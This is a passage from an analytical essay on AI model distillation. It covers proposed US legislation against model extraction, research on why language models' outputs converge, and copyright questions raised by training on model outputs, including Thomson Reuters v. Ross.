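Congress has been considering a law aimed at distillation itself. Republican Bill Huizenga introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), with John Moolenaar on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. In June, Huizenga proposed attaching it to the annual defense bill and having the Commerce Department take the lead instead of the State Department (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The bill was still not law in mid-November, when Hansen urged the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026).

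The bill's original text gives the State Department 180 days to identify foreign organizations that have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed models owned by Americans. The department would publish their names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. A committee of agencies would decide whether to put later offenders on the Entity List, and the president could freeze offenders' US property. The bill also covers foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to get around a model owner's location limits.

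The definition of an attack covers unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model, if the queries evade access controls, use false credentials or break terms that specifically forbid such training. A foreign company that registers honestly, pays and then trains on the answers could therefore meet the definition. Officials could infer its purpose from the volume of queries, their focus on particular skills, or their timing relative to the release of another model. Training that complies with the owner's terms is exempt. In effect, each AI company's contract would determine which foreign developers could face sanctions, even if a court would refuse to enforce the contract.

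The bill's supporters mostly talk about China, but its definition of an "entity of concern" includes any foreign organization that carries out an attack, so it could cover a French or Indian startup. It could not cover an American one, because the sanctions apply only to foreigners. The bill also does not protect openly released models.

Enforcement would probably be modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that agencies would need about five more full-time employees, and that staff and operating expenses would cost $35 million through 2031. It expects the bill to affect very few additional people and organizations. Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (2026) supports the bill as a starting point but calls for changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Sokhansanj's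 *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (2026) argues that policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat.

The other bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act from Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides, is weaker by design. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by organizations from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. These standards might make distillation harder in practice, but they would carry no penalties. Johnson notes that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that open models depend on. The bill would also set up a roundtable of companies and officials to develop standards for using AI in cyber defense. CyberScoop saw the bill before its release and reported on it on October 22, 2026,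 when it was only starting its way through Congress.

In September 2026, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale. H.R. 8283 would allow but not require the president to impose sanctions, so a credible threat of retaliation could limit their use.

### The charge of inconsistency

Klaassen accuses the US government of a double standard, saying it calls it fair use when American companies train on the world's writing but a "malicious attack" when Chinese companies train on American outputs. On September 1 the Justice Department backed OpenAI on fair use, and eight days later US security agencies issued a joint warning about distillation.

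The AI companies answer this view implicitly, by centering their complaints on fake accounts, evaded location limits and broken terms rather than copyright. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues explicitly that the wrong is systematic fraud to gain access, and that distillation itself is a legitimate way to train models. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has likewise called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of open models, according to IIPLA's *Policy Experts Urge Measured Response to Chinese AI Model Distillation Practices*.

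This answer is fairly good as a matter of law. Fair use is a defense to copyright claims and does not excuse fraud, so one can consistently believe that anyone may learn from a text but may not lie to get it. *Bartz* similarly distinguished training on books from pirating them.

But the answer only covers distillers who lie. AI companies' terms also forbid training by a customer who gives a real name and pays in full, and that customer closely resembles a company that buys a book and trains on it. If authors can't charge for what others learn from their books, as Alsup reasoned, it is hard to see why an AI company should be able to forbid learning from its model's answers. The company can reply that its customer signed a contract and a book buyer did not. But many websites' terms restrict crawling, and an AI company that wants its own terms enforced will find it awkward to explain why it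 could ignore theirs.

The commentators who defend the distinction also draw it in different places. War on the Rocks says a breach of terms alone is usually a civil matter, whereas IAPS defines an attack by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the terms. H.R. 8283 follows IAPS's broader definition. Klaassen's objection is much stronger against that definition than against a rule limited to deception.

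### Who gets sued and who distills

The best evidence for this view is the mismatch between the companies that face copyright suits and those accused of distillation. In the public accusations, OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly the teachers, and the accused students are mostly Chinese companies. Anthropic has named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and in June 2026 it accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models (Uren 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). These companies have faced few US copyright suits, although Disney and two other studios sued MiniMax in 2025 over its video generator.

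US courts have difficulty reaching Chinese developers, whether the plaintiff is a novelist or an AI company. These developers therefore show roughly what happens when neither kind of US law constrains them much. If the accusations against them are right, they distill, and cost and capability seem to be reason enough to do so.

If US law did push Chinese developers toward distillation, export controls on chips are a more likely cause than copyright limits on training on books. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, describes distillation as a way for China to get around the chip controls, and CNAS lists it among the ways to make up for a shortage of computing power.

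The behavior of OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence of the law's effect than it appears. A company with one of the best models has few stronger models to learn from, so it would have little reason to distill a rival's even if the law didn't address it. Its success also makes it a likely target for lawsuits. Having a leading model could therefore explain both why a company gets sued and why others distill its models, even if copyright has no effect on distillation.

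American developers a little behind the frontier would be a better test, because they face copyright suits, can be sued for breach of contract, and have stronger models to learn from. xAI is at least one such case. Elon Musk acknowledged in testimony that it had partly distilled OpenAI's models, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", according to IIPLA. Musk had an interest in making the practice sound normal. But xAI has money and assets within reach of US courts, and it was distilling the models of a company its owner was fighting in court. If OpenAI's terms did not stop xAI, they probably do little to deter companies that nobody is watching.

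### Smaller developers and openly released models

Legal limits on human text burden smaller developers more than large ones. OpenAI is also less likely to sue them, since a small company has little money to pay damages. Some influential Americans want to encourage these developers. Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, said he "would do nothing" about Chinese distillation and suggested an "American distillation regime", as quoted in Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026).

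However, these developers don't have to break a contract. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows anyone to train other models on its outputs, so a developer who does this doesn't risk losing an account or violating terms. None of the legal tools above gives an AI company an obvious claim against that developer, and H.R. 8283 would not change this. The Olmo 3 team's switch from Llama to Qwen3 shows how easily a developer can move from a restrictive licence to a permissive one.

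When the French developer Mistral introduced its first reasoning model in *Magistral* (2025), it stressed that it had relied only on its own models and had not used reasoning traces distilled from earlier ones. Mistral described this as a technical achievement rather than legal caution, so it is weak evidence that the law deters distillation, but it suggests that some developers see a reputational benefit in not training on other developers' outputs.

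The law therefore seems to discourage companies that US courts can reach from training on rivals' closed models, but it barely affects training on open models. This could make models less alike if developers replaced their rivals' answers with their own. But they may switch to open models instead, and if most of them choose the same few, the number of models used as teachers might not rise. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot release open models, and Anthropic accuses all three of training on Claude. If the accusation is true, an American startup could comply with every contract it signs and still train a model that picks up some of Claude's habits through these open models.

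## The view that models converge for reasons other than distillation

On the third view, models from different companies would grow alike even if every AI company could enforce its terms of service and no developer ever trained on another's outputs. Developers train their models on much of the same human text with the same objective. They then turn those models into assistants by similar methods, guided by people or reward models that rate familiar answers higher.

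### The same text and the same objective

Many developers probably train on the same large web datasets, such as those derived from Common Crawl, a public web archive. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares models' legal judgments with people's, lists this overlap among the likely reasons models give similar answers, along with next-token prediction and similar fine-tuning. It takes these reasons from earlier work and does not test them.

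Jo (2026) points out in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that next-token training minimizes cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data. If 30 percent of the metaphors about time in human text call it a river and 20 percent call it a thief, any model that learned that text perfectly would use the two metaphors at those rates, whoever built it.

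But two such models would still give varied answers. If the other 50 percent of metaphors used many different images, the two models would choose the same image only about 13 percent of the time. Actual models agree much more than this. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models' answers to open-ended requests had average similarities of 71 to 82 percent. Shared text alone therefore can't explain the likeness, and something must also narrow each model to a few answers.

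Some narrowing may happen in ordinary training, without a teacher model or any attempt to build an assistant. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fitted 10,000 small GPT models to samples of an artificial language, invented so that its variety would be known exactly. Most of the models produced less varied text than the language itself, although training on very few samples could make the text more varied.

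There is also evidence that models can be alike internally without distillation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether distillation causes an internal arrangement that small models share. Two models trained from scratch without a teacher, OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B, ranked seventh and fifth of fourteen on this property, above two Llama models that Meta had distilled from a larger one. This is evidence against distillation as the cause, but it applies only to distillation within one company. Two models can also organize knowledge the same way and still answer differently.

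### Similarity after each stage of post-training

Fortier, Chen and West (*Is Convergence Inevitable?*, 2026) tried to find the training stage at which models' answers begin to narrow. They studied two model families from the Allen Institute for AI: Olmo 3, which the institute pretrained itself, and Tülu 3, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers to each, and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. They repeated the test after supervised fine-tuning, after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and after reinforcement learning.

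| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning. The requests with the most uniform answers at one stage mostly had the most uniform answers at the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. Fortier and colleagues infer that the later stages only strengthen a narrowing that already exists. For Tülu 3, though, preference training added nearly 0.1, which is not small on this scale. The comparison also leaves out the base models, which don't reliably follow instructions, so it can't show how much supervised fine-tuning added.

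Nor does it rule out distillation, because the earliest measurement comes after Olmo 3 has already trained on its teachers' answers.

### The metaphor experiments

To control the fine-tuning text, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model a format ("[topic] is a [image]") but avoided the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. They then sampled 100 metaphors on each topic. One image was clearly the most common for every topic except hope. Time was usually a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map. No fine-tuning example contained these pairings, so the preferences probably came from pretraining.

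Next, the team added one metaphor for each topic and trained again. When the added metaphor used the image that was already most common, that image rose to between 48 and 92 percent of samples, depending on the topic. The average across the five topics rose from 39 to 69 percent. When the added metaphor used the sixth most common image, that image reached only 1 to 12 percent.

In another run, the added metaphors compared time to a sandwich, nostalgia to a cupcake and hope to ice cream. None of these images became common in the model's output. The team repeated the test with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters instead of a small added set, and the food images appeared in none of the samples. The added metaphors still had some effect. After full fine-tuning with the cupcake metaphor, 32 percent of nostalgia metaphors used a photograph, compared with 79 percent without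 it.

Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up test limits this conclusion, because the model learned the sandwich metaphor when they put it into the training set five to seven times instead of once.

This matters for distillation, which uses thousands or millions of examples. Five to seven copies make up 0.5 to 0.7 percent of a training set of about 1,000 examples. The same share of the 2.25 million prompts for Olmo 3's reasoning model would be roughly 11,000 to 16,000 examples. A teacher's stock phrases or style of refusal could easily appear that often. If the number of copies matters more than the share, far fewer would be enough. The experiment shows that a student is unlikely to pick up a strange image from one example, but it doesn't rule out the student picking up a habit that recurs throughout a teacher's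 answers.

Claude wrote the added metaphors, so the experiment was a small case of distillation. Adding one example per topic was enough to make an already common image much more common. Models might therefore learn the possible images in pretraining, while a teacher's answers help determine which one becomes most common. These tests cover one task and one base model, and Fortier and colleagues caution that commercial fine-tuning, which uses much larger and more varied data, may work differently.

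### Base models with no fine-tuning

If the preferences come from pretraining, they should also appear in base models. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete metaphors about the same five topics. With a plain prompt ("Here is a metaphor about time: time is"), the answers varied. When three well-known metaphors came first, the answers were much more uniform. They were most uniform when the prompt began like a chatbot's reply, with "Sure! Happy to help." The table gives the most common image with that last prompt and its share of samples.

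| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |

Before any post-training, base models from three developers produced the same leading images for doubt and for language, as this view predicts. But when the subject was time, Llama and Olmo each gave nearly the same answer in every response, and Llama's answer differed from Olmo's, so a model can become very repetitive without becoming more like other models.

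Post-training may have brought these two families closer together. Fortier and colleagues print one metaphor about time from each of the twelve post-trained Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 versions. All twelve compare time to a river, while the Olmo 3 7B base model mostly compared it to a thief. This is only a hint, because there is one sample per version and the prompts differed. If the change is real, shared pretraining text is a poor explanation for it. It could come from other models' answers in the fine-tuning data or from raters who preferred river metaphors.

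The prompts affected the results a good deal. In a further test, 99 percent of samples compared time to a river or a thief when the prompt began with three clichés, but only 29 percent did when it began with three less familiar metaphors. Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model may contain several sets of preferences, and that the prompt or the fine-tuning data brings out one of them. A preliminary analysis also found that frequency in pretraining text does not by itself predict where a model will converge.

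Recent base models may also have learned from other models, through synthetic data in midtraining, as with Olmo 3, or through web contamination. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because it may have seen more assistant-like text in pretraining. An opening such as "Sure! Happy to help." could lead a base model to imitate the chatbots in its training data. This objection is weaker for the prompt with three well-known metaphors, which doesn't resemble a chatbot's reply but still produced strong convergence. A base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would be a better test. If it also settled on rivers and shadows, web contamination could not be the reason.

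### What post-training removes

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) attribute more of the convergence to post-training. They compared base and post-trained versions of eight open model families, using 64 similar prompts that asked for the best solution to climate change and collecting 50 answers per prompt. Another model listed the solutions in each answer, and the researchers grouped these into 48 topics.

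Base models consistently gave the widest range of solutions. Post-training narrowed the range, and larger post-trained models gave an even narrower one. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher for the large post-trained models than for the smaller base models. Mentions of alternative economic systems, social and political approaches, and nuclear energy all became less common. On poverty and homelessness, the average distance in meaning between solutions fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Post-trained models mentioned universal basic income and retraining more often, and pension or landlord reform less often.

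The two teams' findings are compatible. In both, base models gave varied answers to plain prompts. Fortier and colleagues think post-training brings out preferences the base model already had. Peter and colleagues define homogenization as a loss relative to the base model, so they don't count what the base model would do under another prompt.

Peter and colleagues also estimate a common direction of change across the eight families. If post-training pushes most models toward renewable energy and away from economic reform, their advice becomes less varied and more like one another's. But the study's comparison can't separate the effects of training methods, raters and other models' answers. One of the eight families, Olmo 3, was trained on answers from a model made by Alibaba, and two of the other families are Alibaba's Qwen models.

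*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) came closer to separating the effect of training data from that of training method. It compared three versions of Olmo 3 7B that start from the same base model. The Think version had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning answers from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The Instruct version started from that fine-tuned model and trained on answers from more sources, including several OpenAI models. The RL-Zero version had reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety in meaning remained, averaged over 15 tasks.

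| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety in one step, when it trained on answers from two teachers. The version that never trained on a teacher's answers in post-training kept nearly all of its variety. This difference favors distillation as a cause of narrowing. But Instruct had more teachers than Think and ended up about as narrow. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affects when and how sharply variety disappears more than how much is left.

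RL-Zero was also much less reliable, scoring 50 to 61 percent on a set of grade-school math problems where Think scored 93 percent, so some of its extra variety came from wrong answers. No version learned only from answers written by people, so we can't tell whether the narrowing comes from having a model as the teacher or from training on any fairly uniform set of answers.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

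Preference training could narrow models even if people wrote and ranked all the answers. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, a tendency that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call typicality bias. They write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref(y | x) is the probability a base model assigns to it (a measure of how typical the text is), and ε is noise. If α is above zero, raters give extra credit for typical text.

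The team estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, choosing pairs that raters had judged equally correct. Within these pairs, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07. But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear answer may be both more typical and more useful, so part of α may reflect good judgment instead of bias.

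Training from human feedback usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best possible model under the biased reward is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good answers, only the first factor varies, so training raises their starting probabilities to a power, γ, greater than 1. This favors the answers that were already most likely. Suppose a model calls time a river in 60 percent of its answers and a thief in 40 percent. If γ is 5, the river's share rises to 88 percent.

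Now suppose another developer's model answers "river" 55 percent of the time and "thief" 45 percent. The same bias raises its share of rivers to 73 percent, and the chance that the two models give the same answer rises from 51 to 68 percent, even though neither developer has used the other's outputs. If the second model had instead started at 55 percent thief, the chance of agreement would have fallen from 49 to 32 percent. Typicality bias makes models more alike only where their most common answer is already the same, so the argument still depends on overlapping text or some other source of shared preferences.

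Different prompting can recover some of the lost variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time, variety in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

Some raters are AI models, which makes it harder to separate the third view from distillation. GPT-4 supplied the judgments in UltraFeedback, one of the preference datasets discussed in *Verbalized Sampling*. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), reward models can favor the writing style of the model families that dominate widely used open preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models reflect the leanings of the models they start from. Those based on Meta's Llama favored words about agency, such as achievement, while those based on Google's Gemma favored words about connection with others.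 Two developers who use the same reward model could therefore give their models some of Meta's or Google's preferences without training on either company's text.

### Reinforcement learning that favors one answer

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model even when the rewards contain no typicality bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, study the same kind of objective, a reward R with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model is then

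π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

If two answers start out equally likely, the one with the higher reward becomes exp(ΔR/β) times as likely as the other, where ΔR is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty of β = 0.001, a difference of only 0.01 makes it about 22,000 times as likely, so in practice the model gives only that answer.

If two answers earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the starting model. A rare but correct approach therefore remains rare compared with the common one, however long training continues.

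Removing the penalty doesn't protect variety either. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that a model can then earn the maximum reward either by giving one correct answer every time or by spreading its probability over all the correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing the average reward itself pushes training toward a few outcomes and that the penalty only resists this push. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested right-or-wrong rewards on eight very simple starting models. At one setting, valid outputs rose to an average of 99.6 percent, while variety nearly disappeared.

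These results mostly describe the model that training would produce if it fully optimized the objective. Training usually stops earlier, which may be one reason RL-Zero kept 93 percent of its variety. The mathematics also explains the narrowing of one model's answers better than the similarity between different companies' models. Training leads to the highest-scoring answer or, if rewards are tied, to the answer the starting model was most likely to give. Two developers therefore get the same result only if their starting models or their rewards rank answers similarly.

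### How to tell the two explanations apart

Both explanations predict that models will be alike, so a high average similarity doesn't show which is right. They differ on which models should be most alike, what those models should share, and what should happen when a developer changes its training data.

| Observation | If distillation is the main cause | If shared text and methods are the main cause |
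|---|---|---|
| Which models are most alike | A student and its teacher, or two students of one teacher | Models with similar text and methods, whoever their teachers were |
| What they share | Also includes the teacher's odd phrases, arbitrary choices and unusual mistakes | Mostly answers that are common in human writing or popular with raters |
| A developer switches teachers | Its next model moves toward the new teacher | Its next model changes little |
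| A developer uses no other company's outputs | Its model stands apart | Its model is about as similar as the rest |

Unusual shared habits are the best evidence that models learned from a common teacher. We learn almost nothing if models from several companies call time a river, because people do too. But if they all started calling it a sandwich, a common teacher would be a much better explanation than human text or human taste.

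The same reasoning applies to mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around popular misconceptions, and found that taking the most common of 16 answers lowered accuracy because the most common answer was the misconception. Models from several companies could share such errors just because they learned from the same human writing. A shared wrong answer that people rarely give would be stronger evidence of distillation.

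The prediction about developers who use no other company's outputs is hard to test because almost any model trained on recent web pages has learned from some AI-generated text. Developers whose models share a teacher may also use similar web data and reward models. A fair comparison would therefore match models on ability, release date and training text, then measure how much more alike two models are when they share a teacher.

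## Does text written by a model escape the copyright in its sources?

Copyright pushes developers toward model outputs only if those outputs are legally safer than the human writing they replace. Somebody else may own part of a model's answer, even though the AI company generally can't claim copyright in it. If a chatbot recites a song lyric, the songwriter keeps the rights in the lyric. A developer who trains another model on that answer copies the lyric again.

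Few model answers recite a source. Whether the rest infringe copyright depends partly on how much of a source's protected expression they contain. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) summarizes the usual test, under which an owner must show that the defendant had a reasonable opportunity to see the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Copyright covers original expression but not ideas, so it protects a cookbook's text but not the method of cooking a dish.

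By this test, a model that explains a theorem in new words should take nothing protected from the textbook it learned from, but a model that retells a novel may take a lot, because expression includes more than exact wording. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, cite a case in which a "Seinfeld" trivia book infringed the television series by using its dialogue, characters and plot details. Text about mathematics is therefore safer than fiction, whether a model or a person wrote it.

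### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The closest appellate case concerns a legal search engine built by Ross Intelligence. A lawyer typed a question in plain language, and the engine returned passages from about ten million judicial opinions, which nobody owns. Its main competitor was Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it summarizes.

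Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence to train on Westlaw's content, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then bought training material from a contractor, LegalEase Solutions. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the appeal court's opinion, describes how LegalEase made it. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". Its drafters based the questions on thousands of Westlaw headnotes. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross's program learned from the choices of Westlaw's editors as well as their wording.

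ROSS Intelligence (2025) said it used 0.076 percent of more than 28 million headnotes, or roughly 21,000, and stressed that the engine's answers contained no Westlaw content. Thomson Reuters proved copying by comparing the headnotes with the memos, not with the engine's answers. Ross's own expert had said that the questions matching 2,830 headnotes closely resembled those headnotes and differed a good deal from the opinions. The trial judge checked those 2,830 and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 had been copied. A question that looked more like the headnote than the opinion was "strong circumstantial evidence" of copying, as quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Breaking court rules that developers use of copyrighted material to train AI*.

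The same judge had at first left fair use to a jury, but shortly before the trial Bibas (2025) revised that opinion and ruled for Thomson Reuters. According to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training is not*, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market counted against Ross, while the two less important factors favored Ross. On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

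Ross argued that it trained on rewritten text and that its product never showed users the original. These defenses, which a developer using synthetic data might also want to raise, were not enough. The court treated training as an intermediate step in building a competing service and called the use "minimally transformative at best", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Thomson Reuters also accused Ross of bad faith because Ross got the content through LegalEase after it was refused a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted* (2026). A developer who switched to model outputs because an owner had refused a licence would invite the same accusation.

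### How far the ruling reaches

People wrote the memos, but this probably matters little. The trial judge compared the texts, and the comparison would have given the same result if a model had written the same questions.

It matters more that Ross's engine was not generative. Chatbot developers can still argue, as in *Bartz*, that their training serves a new purpose, at least against novelists whose books a chatbot doesn't replace. That argument is weaker against publishers of reference works, such as wikiHow or Britannica, if people ask a chatbot instead of visiting the publishers' sites.

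On appeal, Ross also conceded that the contractors copied headnotes and that it was responsible for what they did. The Third Circuit therefore didn't decide how closely rewritten text must follow its source to count as a copy, or when a company is responsible for somebody else's rewriting. Unlike Ross, which hired LegalEase, a developer who downloads a public dataset of DeepSeek R1's answers hasn't hired anyone to produce the text. That developer would still make its own copy of any protected passage in the dataset. Cohen notes that courts generally treat infringement as strict liability, so not knowing about the passage may not be a defense.

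The ruling binds federal trial courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were California cases, and the *New York Times* is suing OpenAI in New York.

Commentators disagree about whether the decision was right and how much it should worry AI companies. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) contends that the court got the merger doctrine wrong and harmed fair use. Under merger, copyright doesn't protect a phrase if there are very few ways to express the idea behind it. Headnotes are a plausible example because an editor has few ways to state a court's holding briefly and accurately. If other courts applied merger more broadly, short factual texts would get little protection, and developers could rewrite or even copy them with less risk.

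In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), the rightsholders' group Copyright Alliance treats the ruling as a warning to the AI industry. The court took care to say that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in pending suits almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The ruling is most dangerous for a developer who rewrites one publisher's material to build a substitute for it. Its effect on a general chatbot is harder to predict, because a court could compare the chatbot with the one work at issue or look at everything people use it for.

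### Rewriting a document and answering a question

Developers make synthetic data in two ways that carry different legal risks. One is to have a model rewrite an existing document, as the Olmo 3 team did when it ran mathematical web pages through Qwen3. This closely resembles what LegalEase did. Each new text has an identifiable source, and the developer plainly had access to it. Copyright owners also have the exclusive right to make adaptations, which lawyers call derivative works. The developer still needs human text, because it has to copy the page before a model can rewrite it.

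The other way is to ask a model questions and train on its answers, with no source document in the prompt. Most distillation for post-training works this way. An answer may draw on thousands of the teacher's training texts but usually resembles none of them closely, so an author would struggle to show substantial similarity. The exception is a passage the teacher has memorized, such as the lyrics in the *GEMA* case. Under the Munich court's reasoning, a student that learned the same lyrics from a teacher's answers could presumably infringe too.

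A developer might compare distillation to a clean room, a method software companies use to imitate a product lawfully. One team studies the product and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the product builds a new one from the description. The teacher model would be the first team and the student model the second.

Cohen gives a mathematical definition of a clean room that shows when the comparison fails. For a dataset D and a copyrighted work c, the clean version of the dataset is

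scrub(D, c) = { w in D : w does not stem from c }

Here "stems from" means that w is a derivative work of c (or c itself). So deleting a novel from the training set is not enough if an adaptation of it remains. A collection of a teacher model's answers would be clean with respect to the novel only if no answer was derivative of it. This definition is meant for proving theorems, and Cohen doesn't claim that courts would adopt it. But it matches the reason clean rooms work in practice, which is that only ideas pass between the teams.

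Cohen also proves that differentially private training, which limits how much any single item can affect the model, gives clean-room protection if the developer first removes duplicates in the copyright sense, meaning multiple items that stem from the same work. Rewriting makes that condition harder to meet, because a hundred paraphrases of one article may all stem from the same work even though their wording differs. Cohen accepts the criticism that it is unrealistic to produce enough clean data to pretrain a large model this way.

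### The copyright laundering argument

Mukherjee and Chang argue that training on model outputs can protect a developer even when someone in the chain infringed, because it destroys the evidence. In their example, a developer trains a first model on copyrighted works, filters its outputs to remove obvious matches to a source, and trains a second model on what is left. The second model's outputs train a third, and so on. An author who sues over a late model can't point to a passage that resembles the original book, and can't easily show that the book influenced that model. They call this copyright laundering and contrast it with *Ross*, where the court could still match memos to headnotes.

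They consider several existing rules and find that none would help much. Courts can infer copying from a "striking" similarity, but filtered outputs will seldom be that close. If courts accepted a similar overall feel instead, they would punish coincidences, because these models learn from so much text. Copyright doesn't protect an author's style. Courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep, but here the developer has designed a process that never creates the evidence.

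Their solution borrows from US criminal procedure, where courts exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search as "fruit of the poisonous tree". The rule they propose for AI works as follows:

1. A court finds that the training of a first model was infringing, either because the developer obtained the works unlawfully or because the training was not fair use.
2. Courts then presume that any dataset or model "principally derived" from the first one is tainted. They would look at how much of the training data came from the first model and whether it supplied a core capability.
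3. The later developer can rebut the presumption by proving that its model has an independent and lawful origin, or that it has rebuilt the model or verifiably removed the tainted material.
4. If it can't, the author can sue over commercial use of the model without showing that any output resembles the original work.

Such a rule would make distillation much riskier, because a developer would inherit the legal problems of the teacher model, whose training data it usually can't inspect. At present the rule would seldom apply in the United States, because *Bartz* and *Kadrey* both held that training was fair use. But Mukherjee and Chang, citing *Bartz*, count training on pirated books that a company keeps in a permanent library as unlawful sourcing. On that view, a model trained mainly on Claude's answers could be suspect. Anthropic settled before trial, so it is unclear whether any existing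 finding would trigger the rule.

Copyright law has no such rule now. As Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge, courts generally ask whether the final product infringes, not whether somebody broke the law while making it. Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict version of the rule could penalize valuable products that infringe nothing. He suggested that courts consider the wrongdoer's state of mind, how easily the owner could detect infringement, and how much the final product adds of its own. Mukherjee and Chang reply that intent is too hard to establish when many people and automated steps separate the first model from the last. This reply seems weak for distillation, since somebody at the company chooses the teacher model and there are usually records of the choice.

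A more basic objection is that the rule could give authors control over ideas. Suppose a teacher model learns chemistry from an infringing copy of a textbook, and a student model learns chemistry from the teacher. If none of the textbook's expression reaches the student, the student contains nothing from the textbook that copyright protects, although the author still has a claim against the teacher's developer. The proposed rule would let the author sue the student's developer too. The rule makes most sense where expression probably did reach the student and only the proof is missing, but courts would have trouble telling those cases apart from the chemistry example.

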